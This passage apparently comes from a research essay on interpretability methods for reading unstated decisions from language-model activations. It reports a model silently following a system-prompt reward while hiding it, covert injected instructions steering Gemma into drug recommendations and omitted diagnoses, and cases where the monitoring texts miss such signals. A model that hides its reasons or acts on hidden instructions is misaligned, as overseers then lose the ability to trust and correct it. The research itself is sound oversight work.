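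For a refusal, researchers could check whether the J-space contains words such as "refuse" or "illegal" while the model plans to help in its written reasoning. But finding no such words at the boundary would not rule out a late check. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that routine tasks can bypass the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, the model named the wrong language if asked, but still continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. Refusing an obvious request for a weapon may be just as routine. The paper also notes that the method finds only ideas that fit in a single token.

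Natural-language autoencoders give fuller descriptions. They consist of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them together to reduce the difference between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ, and measured success as

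variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the text is no more useful than always guessing the average, and 1 means that the reconstruction is perfect. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

These texts also allow causal tests. In one, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the verbaliser's text so that even numbers brought a penalty, rebuilt the activation from the original and edited texts, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave more odd numbers than it did after a random change. However, the original behaviour was brittle and didn't appear to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

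The same edit could test a late check. Researchers would change "intends to help" to "intends to refuse" at a boundary token and see whether the answer changes to match. This takes relatively little compute because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing five boundary tokens takes about 2,500 tokens, while describing every token in a 5,000-token chain of thought takes 2.5 million.

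Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalisers' texts often included made-up details of the input, and that this didn't improve with training. General themes were more reliable than specific claims, and a claim that recurred over several tokens was more likely to be true. The texts also often miss signals. In a blackmail test, they showed suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Even the texts for tokens right beside a written suspicion often showed no sign of it.

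*What the model knows but does not say* found a larger blind spot. One covert form of injected instruction made Gemma-3-27B recommend a particular drug in all 50 of its answers, but a judge reading the verbaliser's texts flagged only 7 of them. On another attack, which made the model leave out a diagnosis, the judge flagged 49 of 50 from these texts and 2 of 50 from the answers. How much the tool reveals can therefore vary widely between hidden instructions.

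The opposite error is a bigger problem for the question of refusal. According to a critical evaluation cited in the same study, a verbaliser may report its own knowledge instead of what it reads in the activation. The risk is serious because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study. Suppose an activation contains only the topic of phishing. A verbaliser that has learned how chat models treat phishing might write that the model is preparing to refuse, even if the model has decided nothing. The verbaliser could then report an early "decision" for every harmful prompt, including those the model goes on to answer.

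For each contested prompt, researchers could sample many responses, verbalise the activations at the boundary tokens, and ask a judge to predict from those texts which responses will be refusals. Because the responses share a prompt, the judge can't rely on knowing how models usually treat the topic. A second judge would make the same prediction from the written chain of thought alone. If the first judge does better, the activations probably contain something about the decision that the model didn't write down.
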